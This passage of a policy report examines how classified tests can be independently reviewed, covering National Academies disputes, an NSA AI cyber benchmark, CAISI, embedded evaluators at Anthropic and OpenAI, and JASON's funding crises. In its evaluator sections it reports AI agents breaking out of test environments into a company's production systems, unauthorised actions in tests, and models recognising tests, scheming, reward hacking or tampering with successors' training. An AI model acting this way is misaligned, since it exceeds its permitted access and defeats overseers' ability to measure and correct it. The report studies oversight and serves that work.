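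The committee concluded that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a fire in the metal cladding around the fuel could release large amounts of radioactive material. The National Academies' *Summary for Congress* lists two remedies that appeared feasible: rearranging the fuel in the pools and providing water sprays that would still work if the building was badly damaged. Dry casks had inherent security advantages for older fuel, but the committee wanted more analysis before anyone decided whether to move fuel into them sooner.

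The committee delivered its classified report in July 2004, was discussing a public version with the Commission by August, and sent it a draft in November. Wald (2005) reported in *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* that the Commission objected to what officials call aggregation, meaning that the draft contained no secret facts but a reader could combine its material into something useful to an attacker. In March the Academy took the unusual step of sending its own version to members of Congress.

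A few days later, on 14 March 2005, Nils Diaz, the Commission's chairman, sent Congress a rebuttal. He wrote that some of the committee's scenarios were unreasonable and that some of its ideas "lacked a sound technical basis". The public could read the rebuttal, but not the report. The Academy's executive officer called its description of the report incomplete and inaccurate. An author and two reviewers agreed with him but told Wald that they couldn't say what the report contained. Some officials who had seen the report suspected the Commission of suppressing embarrassing criticism, according to *Report challenges N-storage*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

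Diaz (2005) told a congressman who had asked about the delay that the two sides reached an agreement on 30 March. The public report came out on 6 April. According to a note in the National Research Council report, the public version kept all the findings and recommendations of the classified one, with some slightly reworded. Diaz wrote in May that it contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version submitted for review.

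This doesn't prove that the Commission acted in bad faith. An attacker can learn from a collection of harmless facts, and the committee was still meeting to work on the public version in January 2005. But after months of talks, the dispute ended within weeks of the Academy's appeal to Congress, and the final text suggests that the Commission had less to protect than the delay implied. The Commission also had an advantage that no reviewer should have, because for about three weeks the public could read its reply to its critics but not the criticism itself.

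Secret studies can also be hard for officials to find again. A later GAO report on spent fuel recommended that the Commission develop a way to find all the classified studies on the subject.

### The power grid: five years in security review

Diaz had promised that future reviews would go faster. The Academies' next such dispute, with the Department of Homeland Security, lasted much longer.

The department had commissioned a study of how terrorists might attack the electricity grid. The committee's 18 members included engineers, former state regulators and several people from power companies, and six of the members briefed the committee themselves. They began in autumn 2004 and met six times in 2005 and 2006. According to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), they gathered their information from public sources and were deliberately vague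 about some weak points to avoid giving terrorists a "cookbook".

The committee finished the report in autumn 2007 and meant to publish it by the end of the year, but the contract required a security review first. In August 2008, after long discussions, the department classified the whole document. The Academies asked for the written guidance behind the decision and didn't get it. In August 2010 they formally asked for another review, and two years later the department cleared all but several pages. The report came out on 14 November 2012. Aftergood noted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012) that the department had classified the report over its authors' objections.

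The committee had found that an attack could black out large regions for weeks or months. It was particularly worried about high-voltage transformers, which are often custom-built, mostly come from abroad and can take months or years to replace. The committee proposed a stockpile of smaller, general-purpose transformers for emergencies. The National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012) says the department later worked with the industry to develop such a transformer. The Academies' presidents wrote that the committee's report had helped the department focus on this research.

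So the sponsor got some use out of the report while it was secret. The power companies also needed it but couldn't read it, even though more than 90 per cent of the American grid is privately owned. An AI committee could face the same problem if it found, for example, that a benchmark underestimated attacks on hospital networks, because the people who run hospitals would be outside the government.

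The committee worked from public sources, but this gave it no protection because the government can classify information that others produce for it. The duty to publish an abbreviated version helped little once the department had classified every page. In the end only several pages stayed secret, and cleared readers can ask for them. The Academies could have published the same version in 2007, with those pages in a classified annex, if the department had agreed then on which pages to withhold.

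The Academies might also have pushed harder over the grid study. They took the spent-fuel dispute to Congress about four months after submitting their draft, but waited two years after the grid decision to request a new review. They may have had less leverage with the grid study because its customer was the department that had classified it, whereas Congress had ordered the spent-fuel study and was waiting for it.

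### Bulk collection: an answer within a year

The NSA, whose director now decides which AI models are covered, came under review itself after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the extent of its surveillance in 2013. The agency was collecting telephone records in bulk, mostly about people it had no reason to suspect. A presidential directive of 17 January 2014 led to the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), which examined whether software could let the agency collect information about particular targets instead.

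The committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection. If the NSA identifies a new terrorist suspect today, it can find out whom he called two years ago only if somebody kept the records. *Science panel* (Dilanian, 2015) reported this on 15 January 2015, when the 85-page report came out, just under a year after the directive.

The committee took no position on whether bulk collection was a good idea. Someone could accept its answer and still think the agency should give up the old records, because they are rarely useful or because keeping them invades people's privacy. But the question and the answer were both public, so readers could tell what the committee had left open.

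The agencies' choice of briefings may also have influenced what the committee looked at. It paid particular attention to metadata, such as the numbers and times of calls but not their content, and the National Research Council report notes that the agencies' briefings focused on this. The emphasis was reasonable, since the NSA had been collecting metadata in bulk. But the committee wrote that it couldn't study the whole system by which analysts combine information from many sources, and members would have had difficulty knowing what they were missing.

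### A committee for the AI benchmark

The Academies have a reputation for slowness, but in these four cases the committees themselves were not always to blame.

| Study | Time the committee took | Further wait for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 18 months from first meeting | None apparent |
| Spent fuel | 5 months from first meeting to classified report | Nearly 9 months |
| Power grid | About 3 years | 5 years |
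| Bulk collection | Less than a year from the directive | None apparent |

The spent-fuel committee delivered its secret report about as quickly as JASON would have, probably because Congress had set a deadline. The time before a first meeting is harder to shorten, because the Academies need a contract, members, a comment period and often new clearances, while many Jasons are already cleared when a question arrives. Public comments alone would take up 20 days of the 30-day access period for a new model, so no such committee could be set up and report in that time. It could review the benchmark, unless the agencies replaced it first.

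One advantage of a committee with both cleared and uncleared members is that it could include foreign researchers and people who don't want to spend months on a clearance. The uncleared members would also force the cleared members to explain which conclusions depended on secrets. Such a committee could use public benchmarks as examples to study how officials should choose a threshold, or how often they should update the tasks.

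A committee with only some cleared members would be less suited to checking the test itself. The secret details turned out not to matter much to the argument in the cryptography study, but an argument about a benchmark may depend entirely on them. Suppose half the tasks use software flaws that researchers have already described online. A model might do well because its training data included the published solutions, and only someone who had seen the tasks could point this out. The uncleared members would have to endorse a finding they couldn't check or leave it to their cleared colleagues.

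The whole committee could sign the public report, and the cleared members alone could sign a classified annex on the tasks, so that readers would know whose judgement each part represented. If the members wrote the two parts separately from the start, an argument about the annex need not delay the public report. An official could still delay it by raising the aggregation objection, even if the text contained no secrets.

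The contract could require the agency to hand over its classification guidance before the committee starts writing, to finish its security review within, say, 60 days, and to justify each deletion. An agency that expects criticism has little reason to agree to such terms, so Congress would probably have to write them into the law ordering the study. Congress would also do better to have the committee deliver the classified version to it directly, as the spent-fuel committee did, so that the agency under review isn't the only one to receive it.

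## The case for other arrangements: government testers and company-admitted evaluators

Neither JASON nor a National Academies committee could test a new AI model every few weeks, so somebody else has to. Some argue that government employees should do it, and that money for a panel would be better spent on hiring more of them. Others favor evaluators admitted by the companies, because most of the secrets about a frontier model belong to the company that built it, which can share them with anyone who signs a contract. Some critics would publish most of the government's framework before asking who should review the rest.

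### Government staff as testers

The United States had government testers before the executive order. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to their models since 2024. In spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never been able to use.

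Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safety guardrails. A publicly available model will usually refuse to write an attack, so testing it may measure the refusals instead of the underlying ability. CAISI's staff tested whether the models could help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, and whether they showed autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control. A company has good reason to limit who handles a model with reduced guardrails, and it may find a small team of government employees easier to trust than a group of visiting professors.

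Government staff can also get threat intelligence, at least in principle, whereas the Academies' committee on spent nuclear fuel never obtained the details of the attack that a plant had to withstand. An NSA employee could look up what a foreign hacking group did last month and write a test task that resembles it. CAISI's staff work for the Commerce Department, so they would have to ask the NSA and show a need to know, but their request would probably get further than an outsider's.

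Continuity is another advantage. When a score suddenly jumps, a team that has tested 40 models has a better chance of telling whether the new model is more capable or the testing software has changed. AI testers can gain this knowledge much faster than JASON's members did with nuclear weapons, because they repeat the work so often.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the further advantage of not answering to the US government. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the institute works with Anthropic on the safety and security of the company's models. The institute's published cyber results include the 19 unauthorised actions that two American models took during its tests. So a government tester can handle dangerous capabilities and still tell the public when a test goes wrong. If the NSA rated a model harmless and the British institute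 then watched it break into a well-defended network, US officials would have to explain the difference. This comparison would work only for models that both had tested, and British testers presumably need the companies' consent.

The main objection is that government testers would be judging their own tests. Suppose an NSA employee notices that too many of the benchmark's tasks have published solutions. She would report this to the people who chose the tasks, who might already have used those tasks to grade several companies' models. They might fix the benchmark or decide that the problem was too awkward to admit, and nobody outside would know which they had done.

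Events at CAISI give some reason to worry. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. He had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job. His removal was reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. It is reasonable to object to a director who has just left a company his staff will test, but officials could have raised that before hiring him. The reported order to stop publishing reports on leading models came soon afterwards.

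Federal agencies in general may also be losing some of their independence. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. It proposes that private auditors do the testing under federal supervision.

CAISI, which had fewer than 200 staff in the spring, also has little power over the companies. Its agreements with the five developers are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot demand documents or block a release.

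One agency could review another's test. CAISI's staff, for example, know the subject and could start reviewing the NSA's benchmark without waiting for a new committee. Such a review would be cheap and probably worth doing, but both agencies answer to the same President, and an official who dislikes the result could stop it.

None of this is a reason to do without government testers. A panel could take on the smaller job of checking whether their tests are sound, which the testers are badly placed to do themselves.

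### Secrets that belong to companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes two kinds of information that the company can't publish: information that would be useful to malicious actors, and commercially sensitive information, such as details of its training methods and computing power. A confidentiality agreement can cover both, so an evaluator could begin work without waiting months for a security clearance.

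Evaluators with access inside the company can also look at more than the finished product. Under the federal framework, officials reportedly ask for models as close to launch-ready as possible. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing at that stage is too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment and, as The Next Web reported, reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version couldn't have caught it.

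A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. During that time the model could, for example, tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when they see something worrying. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This could directly affect the NSA's benchmark, and the best evidence of it might be in training records that only the company holds.

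Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* a profession of independent auditors with this kind of access. The auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with outside standards. They would look at four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally.

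The proposal has four levels of assurance. The higher the level, the less auditors rely on what the company tells them. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier developers in general. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

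A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This resembles need-to-know access and a classified annex, but without the government. The proposal also handles outdated findings better than most classified reviews do. An audit could become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held.

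Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the penetration testers they hire to attack their networks. The comparison with financial auditors is only partly reassuring, because the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited and a supervisory board can punish a bad auditor. The paper recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI systems.

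Among the paper's many co-authors are staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that have since agreed to do this kind of work for AI companies. They know its practical problems well, and they also have an interest in there being more of it. (Co-authorship didn't mean that a person, or an employer, endorsed every claim.)

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Both companies have since made agreements with outside organisations, but on very different terms.

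Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

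On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
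| Who goes in | Six METR staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No company veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | None for METR's August–October assessment, apart from free use of models | None, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

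Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This is close to what a cleared panel would do for the NSA's benchmark, since both groups would check whether someone else's test measures what it is supposed to measure.

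Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A cleared panel could ask for the same right. A public list of refusals would have helped readers of the Academies' cryptography report, though it would have covered only what the committee knew to ask for.

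The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce can therefore appeal to someone other than OpenAI's managers, though the committee is still part of the wider organisation.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

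Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the company hadn't kept its promise. OpenAI may need time, and it has told Transluce that it intends to allow broader access in early 2027. Still, a promise of employee-level access had become a set of limited pilots in about nine weeks, and the outsiders could do little beyond pointing this out.

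### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Most of the work also happened before Anthropic announced the employee-like terms, so it is too early to judge what those terms will yield.

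The team wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. An outsider with only public information couldn't have made most of these calculations.

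METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the report's early-warning threshold. The disagreement is significant because a company that misses its own warning sign may be late with the precautions that follow. METR published it even though Anthropic had the power to redact.

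But readers can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but a company could give it for removing almost anything interesting about its research.

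Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White replied a week later that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Congress, by contrast, received the classified report on spent nuclear fuel. Byrne's committee was in a weaker position than Congress because it was asking a foreign company for its trade secrets, but the episode shows that a commercial secret can be harder for legislators to see than a government one.

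METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If officials allowed it, a cleared panel could do something similar in the public part of a report, so readers would know which conclusions they were taking on trust.

### Access that a company can withdraw

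Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job.

Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The complaint is fair, but it would also apply to many of the people a cleared AI panel would want to recruit, because the field is small and its experts know one another.

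Funding is a related problem. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic, so its money has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the necessary capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want its customers to feel confident about the technology. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

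The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a partial solution, in which a federal clearinghouse would collect fees from companies that opted in, accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. A company would then help to pay for its auditor without choosing it, much as a sponsor pays JASON without choosing the members. Companies could still stay out, unless Congress made the scheme compulsory.

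Even a permanent and well-funded evaluator inside a company couldn't see the government's secrets. She might discover that the company had given the NSA a weaker version of its model, or that the model had recognised the benchmark as a test, but she couldn't tell whether the benchmark's tasks resembled the methods of a foreign intelligence service. The company might not know either. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) suspected that even a model's developers might not learn its score without clearances.

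The NSA could give a few of these evaluators clearances and show them the benchmark. They would then be a small, unusually well-informed cleared panel, but either the agency or the company could end the arrangement.

### Is the secrecy itself the fault?

Some critics care more about whether evaluations are public than about who conducts them. Juan Londoño made this case in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that evaluations are meant to let people know whether a company's safety claims are sound, and that secret ones can't do this. When the test is secret, people may suspect that a model passed or failed because its maker has friends or enemies in the White House. Londoño also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage if the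 government had approved its model.

Hickok, who runs a research centre on AI policy, objected particularly to the choice of the NSA. American agencies that approve drugs or check the safety of cars publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and outside experts can eventually examine their records. An intelligence agency's culture depends on secrecy, and the NSA may also help decide which organisations get early access to the most capable models. She doubted that many foreign governments would accept the NSA's word that an AI system was safe to use. An American cleared panel might not persuade them either, because its members would hold clearances from the same government.

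In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, Michelle De Mooy (2026) tried to separate what officials should publish from what they could keep secret. She accepted that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She cited export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so that companies know when the rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review of an AI model.

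De Mooy also wanted a deadline for reviews, and if officials missed it, the model could go on sale. A company would receive written reasons for a decision and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the time taken and the decisions made. Her examples from the summer suggest why these rules matter. The government's export controls had kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks, and roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria.

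The nonprofit Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain the framework. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because companies were already submitting models. Congress also had until 30 September to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse that the executive order set up for sharing information about software flaws. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. The refusal came on 30 October, a month after the congressional deadline.

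Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that, besides national security, the government cited exemptions for information protected by another law and for internal government communications to withhold the framework itself. The exemption for internal communications seems an odd fit because officials went over the text with AI companies in August, although the companies may have seen a different version. Officials also said they couldn't release even part of any record.

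Protect Democracy complained that Congress, the public and technical experts outside the executive branch had no oversight of the process. A cleared panel would address only the exclusion of outside experts. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that keeping the terms and criteria among a few powerful people invites corruption, as well as mistakes that greater openness could avoid.

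Publishing everything would have drawbacks. Hickok acknowledged that an attacker who read the benchmark's tasks could learn which techniques the government knows how to detect. Companies could train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean very little. Publishing even a threshold can encourage companies to evade it. De Mooy noted that a company can keep a model just below a limit on training compute and then improve it cheaply afterwards.

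But these critics mostly don't ask officials to release the tasks. Londoño would restrict the details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Officials could do that now without telling an attacker much. People would then know when a review applies, how long it lasts and what it decided, but they still couldn't tell whether the secret tasks resemble real attacks. Checking that requires reading the tasks, which will require a clearance as long as they stay classified.

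## Can a panel outlast a displeased sponsor?

An agency that lets outsiders read its classified test usually also pays them, and it may not hire them again if they report that the test is poor. JASON's members could rely on their university salaries, but the group couldn't work without a contract.

President Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973. JASON lost its sponsor in 2002 and again in 2019, but each time it found another within months.

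### The committee that Nixon abolished

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) worked directly for the White House, and several hundred scientists sat on its specialised panels. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about government science advisers, PSAC and its small supporting office were meant to provide a check on the "sometimes self-serving" recommendations of federal agencies. The Pentagon could hardly punish PSAC for doubting a missile, because PSAC answered to the President, but it had nobody else to turn to if the President lost patience with it.

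The trouble came from what some of its scientists said in public. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article on missile defence in *Scientific American*. FAS's *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin's list of his own work, describes the article as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. A year later Garwin wrote a report for Nixon on the supersonic transport, a planned airliner partly funded by the government, and he later testified to Congress about it. A chapter of *Advice and Dissent* records that officials of Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club went to court in the dispute over the aircraft, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union.

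The conflict reached a crisis in early 1969, when Nixon asked for money to build Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles. Guyford Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation when PSAC closed, recalled in his memoir *In War and Peace* (2002) that current and former PSAC members had publicly challenged both projects while "ostensibly speaking as private citizens". He was certain that this was an immediate reason for the committee's end.

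On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it would disband PSAC, abolish the supporting office and give some of the science adviser's duties to Stever. Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* noted that the reorganisation would take effect on 1 July unless Congress vetoed it, which Congress did not do.

Nixon's message to Congress, reprinted in the US Code (GPO, 2010), credited the office with helping to strengthen the government's scientific capability. Presumably he meant that the White House no longer needed so much of its own. A later White House paper in the Ford Presidential Library more bluntly described the office as having become a "special pleader" for scientists and often the President's critic. Stever and the White House staff gave similar explanations despite their different loyalties, which makes theirs more believable than Nixon's.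 Still, Nixon abolished the office nearly four years after the request for Safeguard, so this wasn't a sudden act of revenge.

Nixon's complaint had some merit, since a President may reasonably want confidential advice from people who won't campaign against his decision afterwards. But Congress had to decide whether to fund these projects, and some of the scientists best able to judge them were current or former presidential advisers. JASON largely avoids this conflict by giving its sponsors control of its reports and not publicizing who its members are. An AI panel that insisted on publishing its findings would be more exposed to the conflict, as PSAC was.

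Less than three weeks after Nixon resigned in August 1974, the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to President Ford's counsel that most people who had studied the new arrangements for science advice considered them insufficient. That letter is also in the Ford Presidential Library. Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976.

### JASON refuses three members

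According to POGO, DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded JASON from the start, wanted to appoint three new members in 2002. JASON had always chosen its own members and refused. DARPA then ended its 42-year relationship with JASON.

DARPA's break with JASON became public in March. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reported three months of uncertainty as of mid-April, so the trouble probably began in January. The physicist Steven Koonin told the magazine he hoped to have a new contract within a couple of weeks. The Pentagon's directorate for research and engineering, which oversaw DARPA, provided one in June.

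According to the Nautilus Institute, JASON received $3.75 million each year, of which $2.25 million came from the Energy Department and other agencies. These agencies had no known quarrel with JASON, but they paid through DARPA, so the group still had to find a new sponsoring agency.

DARPA may have had a fair point about expertise. Only 19 of JASON's roughly 50 members came from outside physics, and DARPA had moved into computing decades earlier. Three DARPA appointees couldn't have outvoted the rest, but they might have felt some loyalty to the agency whose programmes they were reviewing. DARPA could also have asked to appoint more the next time. JASON risked its whole income to keep them out, which is good evidence that it meant what it said about choosing its own members.

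JASON won the quarrel, but many members felt alienated, and many feared that the Pentagon's attitude to science would deter other experts from advising it. JASON's rescue had depended on support from a more senior office in the same department. Seventeen years later, that office's successor let the contract lapse.

### Ten weeks in 2019

JASON's five-year standing contract was due to end on 31 March 2019. The Pentagon began arranging a replacement in November 2018, asked for bids and planned to name the winner in mid-March, according to an official quoted in Aftergood's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019).

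Instead, on 28 March, the Pentagon's contracting office wrote to MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON, to cancel the competition. According to the letter, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, the research and engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one, so a new standing contract did "not make economic sense at this time". The old contract expired three days later. A separate order that paid for running JASON's meetings and studies lasted until 30 April, which gave the group about a month to find another sponsor.

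The public learned of the decision at a hearing on 9 April, when Jim Cooper, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. Gordon-Hagerty ran the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, which was a major customer of JASON and was trying to commission work from it. She knew only that "something was going on", so the Pentagon had evidently not made sure she understood what it was doing.

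Two days later the Pentagon confirmed that it was ending the arrangement, though it didn't rule out using JASON again (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019). On 25 April, five days before the group's operating money ran out, the NNSA offered a temporary contract because a gap, it said, could harm studies that it and other agencies needed for national security.

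JASON had until 11 May to accept, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The NNSA awarded the contract on 6 June, ten weeks after the Pentagon's letter. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) describes an eight-month, $5 million contract for studies of cyber security, high-altitude nuclear detection and the ageing of plutonium "pits", the cores of nuclear weapons. Another month or two of delay could have forced JASON to cancel its summer session and lose a year's studies.

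### Why one contract mattered to every agency

Each order under the standing contract was in effect a separate small contract. The official told Aftergood that an agency that wanted a JASON study basically had to open another contract.

If the Census Bureau had wanted a JASON study in May 2019, it would have had no contract under which to order one, even if it had the money and JASON had members eager to do the work. It could have negotiated its own contract with MITRE, as the NNSA did, but that took the NNSA about six weeks from its offer, even without a competition. Few agencies would go to so much trouble for a single study.

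JASON also has fixed costs for secure rooms, computers and the staff who manage clearances, whether it does one study or 15. Under the old arrangement a study cost roughly half a million dollars. The NNSA paid $5 million for three, or about $1.7 million each, probably in large part because the fixed costs were spread over fewer studies. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that nobody could run JASON on one study a year, which was all the Pentagon had offered to buy.

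Some of JASON's work continued. FAS listed studies that JASON did in 2019 on biological threats for the Energy Department and on research security for the National Science Foundation. It is unclear how the foundation paid for its study, since the NNSA's contract covered only the NNSA. The foundation may have placed its order before the old contract expired or found another way to pay.

### Was it really about money?

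Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, repeated that the department needed only one study and said the cancellation was part of an effort to get full value from taxpayers' money. JASON cost an average of $6.6 million a year, according to Levinson's Bloomberg Government analysis, *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*. The Pentagon requested $104 billion for research and engineering that year, $9 billion more than the year before. JASON's cost was small by comparison, but an office can still be right to cut a small expense it has no use for.

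It is hard to tell how much the Pentagon would have saved by closing JASON. Levinson's contract data attribute all of the spending from fiscal 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts that agencies paid for their own studies. The data may count money that other agencies passed to the Pentagon as the Pentagon's own. If so, the Pentagon would have saved much less than $6.6 million.

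Saving money also doesn't explain why the Pentagon spent four months arranging a contract for many studies, then decided days before the old contract expired that it needed only one study. Nor does it explain why the department couldn't keep the contract open for agencies that were willing to pay. A letter quoted by Gizmodo mentions an intention "at high levels across the U.S. government" to extend the contract for a year.

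Aftergood suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had contributed to the loss of its sponsorship. He saw a wider trend of agencies limiting independent advice, and the Navy had just abolished its research advisory committee after 73 years. That evidence is circumstantial, and JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, declined to blame politics. FAS later named Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who had refused to renew the sponsorship, but did not give his reasons.

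Griffin's office wouldn't answer Aftergood's questions, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) had seen no official explanation in April. The Pentagon apparently never published any explanation beyond a change in requirements. Griffin may have disliked what JASON told him or had little use for it, and the letter to MITRE doesn't show which.

### Congress steps in

On 3 May 2019, senators and representatives from both parties wrote to the acting secretary of defense. They welcomed the NNSA's help but wanted JASON to have a permanent sponsor, and suggested the research office, the Pentagon's acquisition office or the NNSA. FAS commented that there was no point in forcing the research office to sponsor a group it had no interest in. A reluctant sponsor could comply by keeping the contract open but never asking JASON a difficult question.

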